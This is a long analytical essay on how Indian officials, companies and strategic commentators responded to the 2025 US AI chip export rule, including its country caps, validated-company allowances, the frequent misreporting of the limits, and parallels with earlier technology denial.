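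In July, two months after Washington rescinded the rule, Asaduddin Owaisi, an opposition member from Hyderabad, asked whether India had approached the United States for reclassification out of tier two or for an exemption. His question was the most direct of these and the only one about India's tier. In MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), Prasada gave the dates on which the Commerce Department had published and rescinded the rule, then turned to India's AI strategy. A short reply about the rule's impact was reasonable because the rule was no longer in force, but Prasada also didn't say whether India had asked for an exemption before it was rescinded. Earlier in the year, Abhishek Singh of Prasada's ministry, who ran the IndiaAI Mission, had discussed talks with Washington in a newspaper interview (Grover, in *In talks with the US for easing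 of AI chip curbs*).

### The history that officials cited

No comparison between the rule and India's nuclear exclusion appears in the anonymous remarks of January, the reports of Vaishnaw's appearances at Davos and at the budget discussion, the written answers or the backgrounder. This finding covers only those documents, and officials said more in the same weeks. For example, the foreign secretary briefed reporters on 7 February before Modi's trip, and ministers can face spoken follow-up questions in the Rajya Sabha.

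On 4 February, responding to Rahul Gandhi, Vaishnaw said India had lost the four decades from 1950 to 1990 because the "licensed permit raj", the old system of government permits for private industry, had killed manufacturing. He could have blamed foreign governments for denying India technology instead, since those decades include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the suppliers' response to the 1974 test and the first Cray sale. But Gandhi's Congress party had governed India for most of that time, and blaming Washington would not have helped Vaishnaw answer his criticism.

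A nuclear comparison would also have been badly timed, since Washington had just taken three Indian nuclear bodies off its Entity List.

### Which plans came before the rule

India's plan to acquire AI chips predated the rule. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with its target of 10,000 GPUs, on 7 March 2024. Vaishnaw promised "10,000 or more" that July, according to The Indian Express' *India may start procuring AI GPUS in next two-three months* (2024). The mission invited bids on 16 August, and nineteen companies applied. By the time Vaishnaw reported to Parliament in February 2025, the bidders had installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs on offer. They must have ordered most of those before the US published the rule.

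India's GPU capacity kept rising. On 30 May, just over two weeks after Washington announced the rescission, Vaishnaw put the national total above 34,000 (Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025)). By March 2026 the mission had 38,231 GPUs, for which users paid about 65 rupees an hour, according to IANS (2026). A month earlier, Vaishnaw had announced another 20,000 (Digital India, 2026). The rule may have given companies a reason to hurry in the spring of 2025, but Vaishnaw had promised quarterly additions anyway, and no official attributed the growth to the rule.

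It is less clear whether the plan for an Indian GPU predated the rule. Vaishnaw spoke about the GPU at Davos about a week after the rule, so the rule may have influenced the plan. But India had wanted its own hardware for much longer. The National Supercomputing Mission of 2015 aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the government was already paying for chip design under its semiconductor programme. In the Davos interview, Vaishnaw also described a separate plan to design and make 25 chipsets in India.

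Whatever prompted the GPU plan, the chip would have come too late to help India under the rule. It was due three to five years from January 2025, so in 2028 at the earliest, and the country cap ran to the end of 2027. An Indian design would also have left India dependent on foreign suppliers. The semiconductor programme was then building towards chips with features of 28 nanometres, with 14 under consideration, while the leading AI chips needed far finer processes that no Indian factory had. C-DAC, the state centre that built the PARAM supercomputer, later received $200 million to develop a 2-nanometre GPU by 2030 with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, according to Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*. In January 2026 Vaishnaw discussed "sovereign GPUs" with Nvidia, although the plan was meant to reduce India's need for Nvidia's chips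 (News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets NVIDIA team on sovereign GPUs* (2026)). India was buying foreign GPUs while developing its own, as it had done with the Cray and PARAM supercomputers.

### Why the tone was mild

One explanation is that India had enough chips for the time being. Three days after the rule came out, Mathew (2025) argued in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* that a cap of 50,000 would not affect a government that initially wanted 10,000. The February figures strengthen this argument, since only 4,232 of the GPUs on offer were not yet installed, about 8% of the cap even if each was as powerful as an H100. Chips that had reached India before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

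This holds for the mission in early 2025 but for little else. The cap applied to the whole country, including private companies. DIGITIMES cites industry sources who put India's total computing power at the equivalent of 25,000 advanced GPUs and expected the country to need far more. The mission's target was also modest, since one of MeitY's working groups had recommended a single cluster of 25,000, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs*. By April, an American chip executive was predicting that India would soon exceed the cap, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). If the rule had survived, the chips that the mission added or planned between February 2025 and early 2026 could have used up nearly nine-tenths of India's three-year allowance, counting each chip as one H100.

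MeitY was telling the public that India had nine times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would have made any complaint about chip quantity hard to justify.

The change of president is a better explanation for January. Companies did not have to comply until May, so Trump would decide whether to keep the rule. An Indian minister who denounced it on 16 January would have been attacking a government with four days left, and might have made it harder for the next one to relax it. The plan to wait was public by 20 January. In *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon*, Agarwal (2025) expected India to take its concerns to the new administration. But Trump had been in office for seven weeks when Prasada avoided the question from Shinde and Kale, and the rule was gone when he avoided Owaisi's.

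The remaining explanation, a preference for private bargaining, has the best evidence because an official stated it. India had a channel to the White House through iCET and intended to use it. The rule encouraged this because, as Sahu and Rao observed, it rewarded countries that aligned themselves with American interests. A government hoping for an exception has little to gain from publicly calling the whole system illegitimate, and if it asks for a higher tier and fails, it would rather nobody knew. Industry had sent MeitY at least one representation, according to India Seatrade News, so the ministry knew of the problem when it stayed silent in Parliament.

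The parliamentary answers are weaker evidence of private bargaining than they appear, because Indian ministries often answer awkward questions with a list of schemes. In March 2026, ten months after the tier-two cap ended, another member, Neeraj Maurya, asked almost the same question as Shinde and Kale, and Prasada again described the mission and gave no assessment (MeitY's *देश के विकास पर अमेरिकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2026)). Some of the apparent diplomatic discretion in 2025 may therefore have been ordinary habit. The case for private bargaining rests mainly on what the unnamed official said in January and on the talks that followed.

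## Indian industry's objections, and whether the cap would have constrained India

Indian companies spoke more openly about the rule than their government did. Within a week of its release, the president of a trade association, a founder of the country's computer industry and the managers of a server company had all discussed it publicly. They disagreed about how serious it was, partly because they had different businesses to protect and partly because several people in the debate misread the limits.

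### The semiconductor association's worry about licences

Reporters most often quoted Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), which represents chip and electronics companies. Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* (2025) printed his remarks at length. He expected little effect in the short term, when the IndiaAI Mission planned only about 10,000 GPUs. For larger projects, he worried about "the uncertainty of securing licenses and trade negotiations". He mentioned the quantity cap last, as a limit that an Indian conglomerate might reach in the long run.

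He said in CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban on Exporting* (2025) that data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs might be delayed or scaled down, and that foreign companies would gain an advantage over Indian ones. No data centre in India was close to that size, since the whole country had the equivalent of about 25,000 advanced GPUs.

Chandak also thought India had a good chance of getting its companies approved as validated end users. He argued that India neither re-exported computing chips nor manufactured advanced ones, and that Nvidia and AMD had large design centres there. His claim about re-exports was doubtful. Ajay Shah wrote in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, a Business Standard column of 19 January, that American officials had already seen reports of an Indian company that imported 1,100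 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and sold them to Russia for $300 million. (At more than $270,000 each, these were presumably servers containing several chips.) One case doesn't show that such smuggling was common in India, but anyone in Washington vetting an Indian application would have known about it. Shah advised the Indian government to stop leaks of technology to Russia, China and Iran so that more Indian companies would be validated.

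Chandak sounded more alarmed in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*, where he said that the limit "would soon become a deterrent" and that one representation had already gone to MeitY. The article adds start-ups and universities to those likely to be hurt, which is odd because the exemption for small orders protected them. Chandak accepted that the United States was entitled to protect its national interests but objected to how it had drafted the rule. He raised uncertainty first and quantity second, and did not complain about India's second-tier placement.

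### Chowdhry's "old licensing regime"

Ajai Chowdhry, who had co-founded the computer company HCL in 1976 and now chaired the governing board of the government's National Quantum Mission, said the restrictions brought India "back to the old licensing regime to haunt us again". His statement appears in DQIndia's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*.

Chowdhry almost certainly used "licensing regime" to mean foreign countries denying India technology. He went on to imagine China and Western countries besides the US withholding technologies of their own, such as chip-making machines, and he compared the rule to "the export controls on space and atomic energy that we faced in the past", which foreign governments had imposed. Many Indian readers would take the phrase to mean India's own licence raj, the permit system under which Chowdhry had built HCL and which Vaishnaw blamed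 a few weeks later for four lost decades. Chowdhry may have liked the phrase because it also recalled those permits.

Chowdhry repeated the popular version of the history, in which Indian engineers overcame the controls by creating their own technology. He wanted them to do it again with chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, which anyone can use without paying a licence fee. The Indian Institute of Technology in Madras had already developed its own version. He urged the government to open its chip-design subsidy to companies of every size and to raise the amount from 300 million rupees (about $3.5 million) to between 500 million and 1.5 billion. He thought India might then have its own Nvidia within ten years.

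The sums look small for that ambition. C-DAC's later project to design a single advanced GPU received $200 million, more than ten times Chowdhry's highest figure. Chowdhry's chips, like the government's GPU, would have come too late for the country cap and would have needed a foreign factory. On 16 January, the same week as Chowdhry's statement, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on the contract manufacture of advanced chips and published a list of approved designers. According to Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, companies missing from that list might find it hard to get TSMC or Samsung to make their chips. An Indian Nvidia could therefore have needed US approval to get its chips made.

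Chowdhry feared that any supplier might cut India off from anything. This extended the objection to uncertainty well beyond GPUs, and a better tier would not have resolved it. He asked for neither a larger allowance nor a place in tier one. He also predicted that both the United States and China would resist India's rise. Of the industry figures who commented that January, he came closest to the language of technology denial, and he used it mainly to argue for a domestic subsidy.

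### What the data-centre companies stood to lose

Netweb Technologies builds servers around Nvidia's chips and had supplied the Indian supercomputer AIRAWAT. AI systems brought in about 15% of its revenue. On 20 January, a stock analyst asked its managers whether the American restrictions would hold back growth. According to the transcript of Netweb's *Q3 FY '25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Hirdey Vikram, the head of sales, replied, "We don't foresee any challenge for our business in coming quarters." The chairman, Sanjay Lodha, added that Washington only wanted to keep chips from being diverted to hostile countries.

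Managers have an incentive to reassure investors, and Vikram's answer covered only the near future. Lodha had said earlier in the call that Netweb filled its orders in 8 to 16 weeks. The compliance date was a little over 16 weeks away, so Netweb could deliver all its existing orders before anyone needed a licence. Lodha also mentioned that people were waiting more than six months for time on AIRAWAT, a sign of unmet demand.

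Companies that rent out computing power had more at stake because they needed thousands of chips at once. Yotta, a data-centre company in the Hiranandani Group, offered the IndiaAI Mission 8,192 H100s, according to Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*. That is nearly five times what one buyer could import in a year under the small-order exemption, and under ordinary licences it would have used up 16% of the country cap. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said the government had chosen to let companies "take on the investment risks" instead of buying GPUs itself. Under the rule, those risks would have included having a data centre half empty while waiting for a US licence.

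Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, had the largest plans. It intended to build India's biggest AI data centre within 24 months, using Nvidia's GB200 chips. Outlook Business gives the planned size as one gigawatt and the location as Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Sajai Singh, a lawyer at JSA Advocates & Solicitors whom Hsiao cites, warned that limited supply could stop Reliance's subsidiary Jio from expanding even if it obtained the first batch of chips. He also expected licensing to add cost and delay. According to Outlook Business, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks could all lose ground to American competitors.

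At its full size of one gigawatt, Reliance's data centre would have needed both Washington's approval and a higher chip limit than the rule gave validated companies. In February 2026 Yotta (2026) announced a cluster of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra chips, a newer Nvidia model, to be housed mainly in a 60-megawatt data centre. Even with half as many chips per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would hold more than 170,000 of them. Blackwell Ultra chips are at least as powerful as B200s, so that many would equal about 390,000 H100s or more. A validated company could hold the equivalent of only 320,000 H100s in 2027.

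### Software exporters and the American comment file

India's software and services companies earn far more abroad than its data centres do, and the rule hardly affected them. Shah explained that a bank such as JP Morgan would run its AI hardware in the United States, and engineers in India, employed by the bank or by a firm like Infosys, would connect to it remotely. Services exports had reached $341 billion in 2023–24, and he thought they could still double within a decade. The software industry had grown using Western-designed processors and operating systems. He argued against minding about rank, telling readers to concentrate on making a poor country richer, "and not on pride".

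That may be why a search found no statement on the American rule from Nasscom, the software industry's association. In early 2025 Nasscom was busy with domestic policy. One of its mailers describes its comments on a proposed Indian system for governing AI, including a suggestion that India build capacity to deal with developments in key overseas markets. The search also found no Indian submission to the Commerce Department, which was taking comments for 120 days, but it could easily have missed a letter that exists only in the department's file.

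Indian companies had reasons not to submit comments on the rule. They had already taken their case to MeitY, and Washington announced the rescission just before the 120-day comment period ended, so a company waiting until the deadline no longer needed to comment.

### How the limits were misreported

India's cap of 50,000 GPUs covered the whole period from 2025 to the end of 2027, but much of the debate over quantity treated it as an annual limit, overstating the allowance threefold. Outlook Business reported that India could import 50,000 GPUs "annually". The analyst who questioned Netweb's managers made the same mistake, and they did not correct him. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* still repeated it when the rule ended in May. Jatin Grover's explainer in the Financial Express, which Mathew summarised on a telecom news site,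 gave the correct period within three days of the rule's release.

Others mistook the allowance for a single validated company for India's national limit. Chandak, in India Seatrade News, gave India's limit as 100,000 chips for 2025, 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027. Hsiao reported 320,000 as the total for India. Shah wrote that Tata Communications, Larsen & Toubro, E2E Networks, Yotta, CtrlS and Jio would share 100,000 chips a year "put together", rising to 320,000. Each of the six would have had its own allowance once validated, and the numbers were cumulative totals, not annual ones. Together the six could have held 1.92 million H100-equivalents in 2027 if all were validated, but if none were, they would have competed with every other Indian buyer for 50,000.

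CIO Insider made the opposite error, treating the small-order exemption of about 1,700 chips per company per year as the most any company could buy. Its readers would have thought Yotta's 8,192 H100s were illegal.

A more technical dispute was over how to convert TPP into chips. Nvidia advertises two speeds for the H100: about 990 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 trillion with sparsity, a technique for skipping calculations that don't affect the result. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the defence institute in New Delhi, pointed out that the Bureau's formula used the highest speed a manufacturer claims. On that reading, India's cap was only 24,950 H100s. But the White House fact sheet put the cap at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, which fits the lower speed. The usual figure is therefore right, though the brief was correct that a buyer could not confidently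 work it out from the formula.

### The case that India had room to spare

Sahu and Rao compared the limits with xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster, which had 100,000 H100s. One validated Indian company could have owned more than three times as many in 2027, while the IndiaAI Mission was seeking 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs for the whole country. MP-IDSA also judged that most tier-two countries needed less computing power than the rule allowed them.

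Shah added that most Indian companies would never run into the limits. They could still rent servers abroad, and the small-order exemption would cover the needs of nearly any company that used AI rather than sold it. To run trained models, they could buy weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20, which the rule did not restrict for India. The restrictions targeted data centres for training new models, a field from which he thought India was largely absent.

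His newspaper had taken a different view three days earlier. Business Standard's editorial *GPU Restrictions* (2025) warned that the curbs could delay important projects, because India depended on imported GPUs and would need years to build factories to make its own.

The argument that the cap left India ample room was sound for January 2025 but is weaker as a forecast, because Shah compared the limits with "present usage" and the country cap had to cover three years of growth. A year later Gupta said that demand for AI infrastructure had "already outpaced early estimates", and Business Today's *Budget 2026 must scale IndiaAI Mission to keep pace with surging AI* (2026) reported that GPU demand had risen nearly fourfold in twelve months. Gupta was then asking for a bigger government programme, which would have benefited Yotta. But Indian companies were also committing their own money. In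 January 2026 E2E Networks (2026) told the stock exchange that it was buying B200 clusters for Chennai.

This growth weakens Sahu and Rao's argument less than Shah's, because theirs relies on the much larger allowance for validated companies, though it also requires the US government to validate some companies.

### Newer chips and the 7% rule

The optimists' critics were mainly people who sold or tracked chips. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that in April 2025 an unnamed executive at an American semiconductor company gave two reasons why India would soon pass the cap. The first was that Indian customers wanted the next generation of chips and would reach the limit with roughly 17,000 of them. The second was that a hyperscaler could place no more than 7% of its computing power in India.

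The figure of 17,000 is plausible. It lies between the number of B200s that fit under the cap, about 22,000, and the number of GB300s, about 13,200. Newer chips brought the limit closer because companies wanted at least as many chips as before, each two or three times as powerful. Two days after the rule appeared, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that one cloud company could use up a whole country's allowance with a cluster of 13,000 GB300s, an investment on the order of $1 billion. The small-order exemption would cover fewer than 500 GB300s.

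Yotta's 2026 order supports them. If each of its 20,736 Blackwell Ultra chips is rated the same as a GB300, the order totals about 78,600 H100-equivalents, more than one and a half times the country cap. Even at the B200's lower rating, it totals about 47,000, which would have left fewer than 3,000 for the rest of India over three years.

The executive's other reason is weaker. The 7% rule could not have made India reach the country cap sooner, because chips installed by a validated hyperscaler did not count against the cap. The rule could have limited the hyperscalers themselves, and Microsoft had just announced $3 billion of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure in India, according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India's AI & Tech Growth* (2025). But Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centres, thought American hyperscalers were very unlikely to hit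 the limits on capacity abroad, because they were building so much at home. They made exceptions for Oracle and for Microsoft's plans in Malaysia, but neither concerned India. The executive offered no figures for the 7% rule, so the judgement of Patel and colleagues deserves more weight.

Shah probably underestimated how many chips the 7% limit would have allowed into India. He took 7% of the 100,000 chips that a leading company might add in a year and got 7,000 a year for India. The limit applied to all the chips the company owned, so it could have placed many more there.

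### A worked example from India's imports

In February 2026 Gupta estimated that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion, according to Business Today. At that rate, India would have imported 60,000 to 75,000 from 2025 through 2027. The GPU model determines how much of the allowance these would have used and what share would have had to enter by routes outside the cap.

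| If every chip were | H100-equivalents over three years | Share that must enter outside the basic cap of 50,000 | Share that must enter outside the raised cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An H100 | 60,000 to 75,000 | 17% to 33% | None |
| A B200 (about 2.3 H100s) | 138,000 to 172,500 | 64% to 71% | 28% to 42% |
| A GB300 (about 3.8 H100s) | 228,000 to 285,000 | 78% to 82% | 56% to 65% |

Total imports exceed the basic cap in every row. They exceed the raised cap too, unless most of the chips were H100s.

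The first row is the least realistic. Gupta's figures imply a price of $80,000 to $100,000 per chip, against about $25,000 for an H100 in Shah's column. Some of the difference may be servers and networking equipment, but E2E's and Yotta's orders confirm that buyers were moving to newer models. A mixture of H100s and B200s in 2025, followed by mostly Blackwell chips, would put the total near or above the second row's figure.

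The weakest assumption is that imports stay steady. Imports in 2025 may have been lower than Gupta's figure. Later imports will probably be higher, since Yotta's order alone was as large as his estimate of the country's annual imports. He also expected India to need millions of GPUs over the following five to seven years, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast because he rents out GPUs. In an undated interview, Telecomlive's *Yotta to play the Jio model in pricing GPUs*, he had expected the country's capacity to reach only 100,000 GPUs within a few years.

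### How many chips would have counted

Gupta's estimate covers all of India's imports, but the cap applied only to those under ordinary licences. Comparing the two requires subtracting three kinds of purchase from the estimate, and nobody has published the figures needed to do that.

If the six data-centre builders on Shah's list had each used the small-order exemption in full every year, they could have imported about 30,600 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. In the B200 case, that is between a quarter and a third of what had to enter outside the basic cap. Universities and ordinary businesses would have added their own orders.

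Chips that Microsoft, Amazon or Google installed under universal validated status would also not have counted toward the cap. Gupta's figure does not separate their imports from those of Indian companies. If the three US companies accounted for most of the total, the cap would barely have affected the number of chips in India, though Indian companies would have owned fewer of them. Digital Terminal warned of that kind of dependence on global corporations.

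The largest deduction would have been for Indian companies with national validated status, and its size depended on which companies the American government approved. If it had approved none, India would have been importing 46,000 to 57,500 H100-equivalents a year at the B200 rate, and would have exhausted the basic cap in 10 to 13 months if everything came in under ordinary licences. The cap would have lasted longer because small orders and the hyperscalers' imports could have come in by other routes, but Yotta's order of February 2026 would still have taken nearly all of the country's three-year allowance or exceeded it. If Washington had approved only Yotta, the same order would have used at most 29% of the company's allowance for 2026 and none of India's.

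The same Indian demand could therefore have fitted easily within the limits or not at all, depending on how often Washington granted approvals. Purushothaman KG of the consultancy KPMG told Business Today that the rule would have meant an effective cap of about 50,000 GPUs nationwide, with "fewer GPUs, slower deployments". He was right if approvals were rare, while Sahu and Rao were right that the limits were generous if approvals were common. The rule ended before Washington had to decide how freely to grant them.

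Approval might have been slow even if the US government had been willing to grant it. Patel and colleagues counted 19 certification and policy requirements for validated status and doubted that four departments could coordinate quickly. They also pointed out that shipments after 13 January 2025 already counted against the limits, so a company that kept buying while it waited could use up its exemption, or even its country's allowance, and then be turned down. If it stopped buying, it would fall behind its competitors. An Indian cloud company would have faced that choice in 2025 even if it was certain to be approved in 2026.

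Chandak had therefore ranked his concerns correctly. A higher cap would have helped India somewhat, but a reliable way to get companies validated would have helped much more. Sahu and Rao recommended that the government seek validated status for strategic AI projects first and negotiate the necessary assurances through iCET and the Quad, India's grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. They also wanted the government to help Indian companies pay for the security that American inspectors would expect.

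## How strategic commentators read the placement

Indian companies asked how the rule would affect their orders, while strategic commentators in think tanks and opinion pages were more interested in why India was placed in the second tier. Within days of the rule's release, Pranay Kotasthane, who chairs Takshashila's High Tech Geopolitics Programme, said in The Hindu's *What is U.S.’s new rule for exporting AI chips?* that the limits did not seem to be "a big deal". He thought India's absence from the group of trusted allies and partners mattered more, and that the reason was probably that chips had leaked to Russia.

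Kotasthane and his colleagues at Takshashila wrote much of the detailed commentary that followed, so agreement among those texts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent writers would be.

### A partner ranked below its standing

In The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, from about March 2025, a New Delhi economist found it ironic that India was in the second tier despite iCET, the partnership through which its government planned to raise the matter. After the rule was rescinded, the magazine India's World published Sharma and Prasad's essay *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, which called the placement "a pivotal moment". They took it to mean that Washington would put its own technological lead ahead of strengthening its partners, even as India aligned more closely with the United States.

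In *Ending the licence raj in India-US strategic ties*, Jaishankar (2025) recalled that access to strategic technology was a major reason for the 2005 nuclear agreement, and wrote that India still found American export controls a challenge twenty years later. Like Chowdhry, he used "licence raj" to refer to Washington's controls. He presented the nuclear history as a bargain that the United States had only partly kept, rather than as a memory of exclusion.

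The complaint about rank assumes that a strategic partner should also be a trusted customer. On Kotasthane's explanation, however, Washington could want India's help against China and still doubt that Indian firms would keep American chips away from Russia. Some people in Washington still thought the ranking was a mistake. A Carnegie Endowment article of May 2025 advised the Trump administration to keep some form of tiers but to treat India, Israel and Poland more favourably. That would have largely met the objection to rank but done much less about uncertainty, because Washington could have moved India down again.

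### The rule as a repeat of technology denial

Matthan (2025) argues in *US tech curbs and China's AI success hold lessons for us*, a column for the newspaper Mint also posted on his blog as *Targeted Legislation*, that countries become inventive when they are denied technology. His Indian example is the fibre-optic gyroscope, which measures rotation with light and has no moving parts. In his account, the Missile Technology Control Regime stopped India from buying navigation components, so India had "no option" but to start its guided missile programme, which produced a gyroscope smaller and lighter than the ones it could not buy. His Chinese example is DeepSeek. He hopes the new American rule will push Indian companies to build their own AI models, and asks what would happen if the foreign models they depend on became unavailable.

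The dates do not fit the first example. India launched its guided missile programme in 1983, and the G7 countries did not announce the missile regime until 1987. As with PARAM, the restrictions may have spurred on a project India had already begun.

Matthan also wrote that the rule put India "in the same position as China", but China was in the third tier and almost entirely shut out. Other writers also overstated the rule's restrictions. The economist in The Secretariat thought Indian firms faced a blanket ban on using computing power owned by companies from tier-one countries, and that they might lose access to Meta's Llama models. Indian firms could rent that computing power, and models with published weights, such as Llama, were exempt. Sridharan (2025), in *Time for India to break out of AI slumber*, feared limited access to TensorFlow and PyTorch, free, open-source programming tools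 that the rule did not cover. These misreadings would make a comparison with the old embargoes seem natural.

The economist in The Secretariat also suggested that history might explain the ranking. India had answered the nuclear and space embargoes by developing its own technology, so Washington "probably still perceives India as a defiant state". This is a guess, and US policy in the preceding years counts against it. The United States gave India its most favoured licensing status in 2018 and was removing Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List in the same week as the rule. Defiance also cannot explain why Portugal was in the second tier.

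*Towards techno-strategic autonomy*, published by India's World in early 2025, takes a broader view of technology denial. It calls the rule "compute rationing" and "a throwback to the Cold War", but it also reports that China was blocking exports of tunnel-boring machines to India and stopping Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, from sending equipment and Chinese engineers to its Indian operations. In this view, relying on a few countries' proprietary technology carries the risk of denial, and the United States is only one of the countries that practise it.

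### Terms worth meeting

Sahu and Rao, who wanted India to seek validated status, read the same rule as an offer that "generously rewards alignment" with American interests. They acknowledged that an Indian company that built its data centres to American conditions would tie itself to American suppliers, and that a later switch to hardware from China's Huawei would be costly and impractical. They also doubted that India's government could yet track computing power across different chip types, which the limits would have required. In the long term, they wanted India to explore open hardware designs such as RISC-V, which could reduce the dependence that their short-term advice would create.

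*India needs a strategy reboot after US AI controls* (2025), an East Asia Forum article that the Khmer Post reprinted in March, cites the denied reactors and cryogenic engines but still recommends that India "co-opt" the framework through a bilateral arrangement, using the confidence built over years of technology talks. The article also notes that draft Indian privacy rules might have required companies to keep some data in India, while the American rule let a hyperscaler place only 7% of its AI computing power there. It concludes that together these rules might make it practically impossible for foreign companies to store Indian data in India. That overstates the conflict, since the 7% limit applied to advanced AI chips, which data storage does not need.

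Articles in East Asia Forum and The Secretariat both predicted that Trump would keep the rule in some form. The first cited bipartisan US support for a nationalist AI policy. The economist in The Secretariat thought the rule gave Trump something to bargain with, and compared validated status to a tap that Washington could open and close to pressure other countries to comply. If so, India could meet every condition and still face new ones, which is a serious weakness in the advice to comply. Sahu and Rao recommended continued engagement between the two governments to make approvals predictable.

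### Kotasthane and Tinbergen's rule

Kotasthane himself criticized the rule's design. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, he argued that it broke a principle established by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments. A single instrument set to meet one target will meet the others only by luck. The rule used one instrument, export controls, to try to keep the United States ahead in AI, manage national security risks, let American businesses keep selling worldwide and achieve foreign policy goals.

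A single country cap for India cannot serve four different aims. The cap should be low if the aim is to keep the largest clusters of chips in America, but high if it is to help Nvidia's sales. It should depend on how well India polices its exports if the aim is to prevent smuggling, and on what Indian diplomats want if the aim is to win India's support against China.

The rule had more than one instrument, since the Bureau could separately adjust the cap, validated status, the small-order exemption and the limits on training. Tinbergen's result also concerns hitting every target exactly, whereas governments often settle for meeting each one in part. His argument applies better to the list of tiers. A country's tier reflected both how much Washington trusted its export enforcement and how close the two countries were, so a technical doubt about Indian customs checks looked like a judgment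 of the whole relationship.

Under Tinbergen's rule, the remedy would be a separate policy instrument for each aim. One candidate for stopping smuggling was the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require advanced chips to report their location. But Kotasthane and his co-authors oppose it because they think it would raise costs, invite surveillance and intrude on the autonomy of friendly countries. Their objections leave Washington with few anti-smuggling measures that they would accept. Their position rests on the belief that hardware controls cannot contain AI for long, and Tinbergen's rule does not support that belief.

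### What Takshashila thought India would have lost

Kotasthane wrote the repeal assessment with Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker and Ashwin Prasad, and Takshashila published it on 20 May 2025, a week after the rescission. They concede at the outset that India "could have gotten all the chips it wanted" for the next few years, although only if Washington validated enough Indian companies. They welcomed the repeal for other reasons.

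Multinational companies run large engineering offices in India, known as global capability centres. Under the rule, such an office might have needed authorisation for its chips or found that India's chip allowance had run out. An office in Ireland or Japan would have faced neither problem. The four authors expected multinationals to favour tier-one countries like these for new AI work, which would draw investment and talent out of India. They also thought the rule treated other countries as followers rather than partners and undermined India's strategic autonomy, its freedom to make technological choices without another government's permission.

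The two halves of this assessment are hard to reconcile, because if the limits were far above demand, an office would rarely have found the allowance used up. The argument could still hold if investors look further ahead than three years, or dislike needing permission even when they expect to get it. In either case, the complaint is about uncertainty. The argument is also more convincing for data centres than for jobs because, as Shah pointed out, engineers in India can use computers in America. A Carnegie Endowment summary of an April meeting in Delhi likewise describes the main Indian worry as American companies' ability to build AI infrastructure in India. The Takshashila assessment does not estimate how much investment or talent India would have lost.

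After the repeal, the authors thought the government should reconsider its emphasis on procuring GPUs, because Indian companies could now buy whatever they needed. Yet they also call this "an era of export controls for AI chips", and a government that accepted that description might instead buy GPUs while no cap applied. They see a reason for India to develop a basic ability to make its own AI chips, but they consider rapid progress highly unlikely because India relies on foreign software and machinery.

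The commentators end with a parallel to nuclear proliferation that is unrelated to India's exclusion. They write that history shows ideas spread, and that governments can regulate the pace but not the outcome. They expect AI to be harder to contain than nuclear technology because civilian uses have driven it and many companies develop it in the open. They conclude that countries should agree on open standards and voluntary disclosure instead of seeking dominance alone.

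This argument works for knowledge but much less well for hardware. The physics of nuclear weapons has been widely known for decades, yet most countries still have no enriched uranium, and AI chips are more like the uranium than the physics. The paper's better point is its warning that if governments took control of the most advanced models, the world could divide into countries with access to them and countries left with weaker open-source ones.

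### The same history, opposite advice

Sharma and Prasad see the history of denial as a reason to work with more foreign partners. They want India to "double down on international tech collaboration" and build up foundational strengths "while it still can". *Heads you win, tails I lose*, a later essay in the same magazine, India's World (late 2025), spells out the historical reasoning. It argues that India withstood the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime partly because it had already built basic capabilities with Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France. A country that expects its suppliers to cut it off should therefore learn as much as possible from them first. The essay proposes that India work with Europe on an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and on open versions of chip-design software.

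The columnist T.K. Arun came to nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2025, arguing that in a crisis India could rely with certainty only on "your own companies that wield your own technology". *Why Intel's Chip Deal May Undercut India's Push for Self-Reliance* (Arun, 2025) discusses a plan by Intel and the Tata group to make advanced semiconductors in India. Arun imagined Washington banning sales of such chips to anyone outside "Tier 1", though the tiers had ended seven months earlier, and thought the Tatas would have to comply because they do so much business in America. His model was China, which had responded to American bans by making more of its own chips.

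Commentators who favour collaboration and those who favour self-reliance start their histories at different points. Matthan starts when foreign suppliers stopped selling to India, and so credits Indian engineers. *Heads you win, tails I lose* starts a generation earlier, when foreigners were still teaching those engineers. The earlier start explains more. India had a reactor to learn from before 1974 because Canada had supplied it, whereas ISRO lost its Russian partner before the technology arrived and needed about twenty years to fly its own cryogenic engine successfully.

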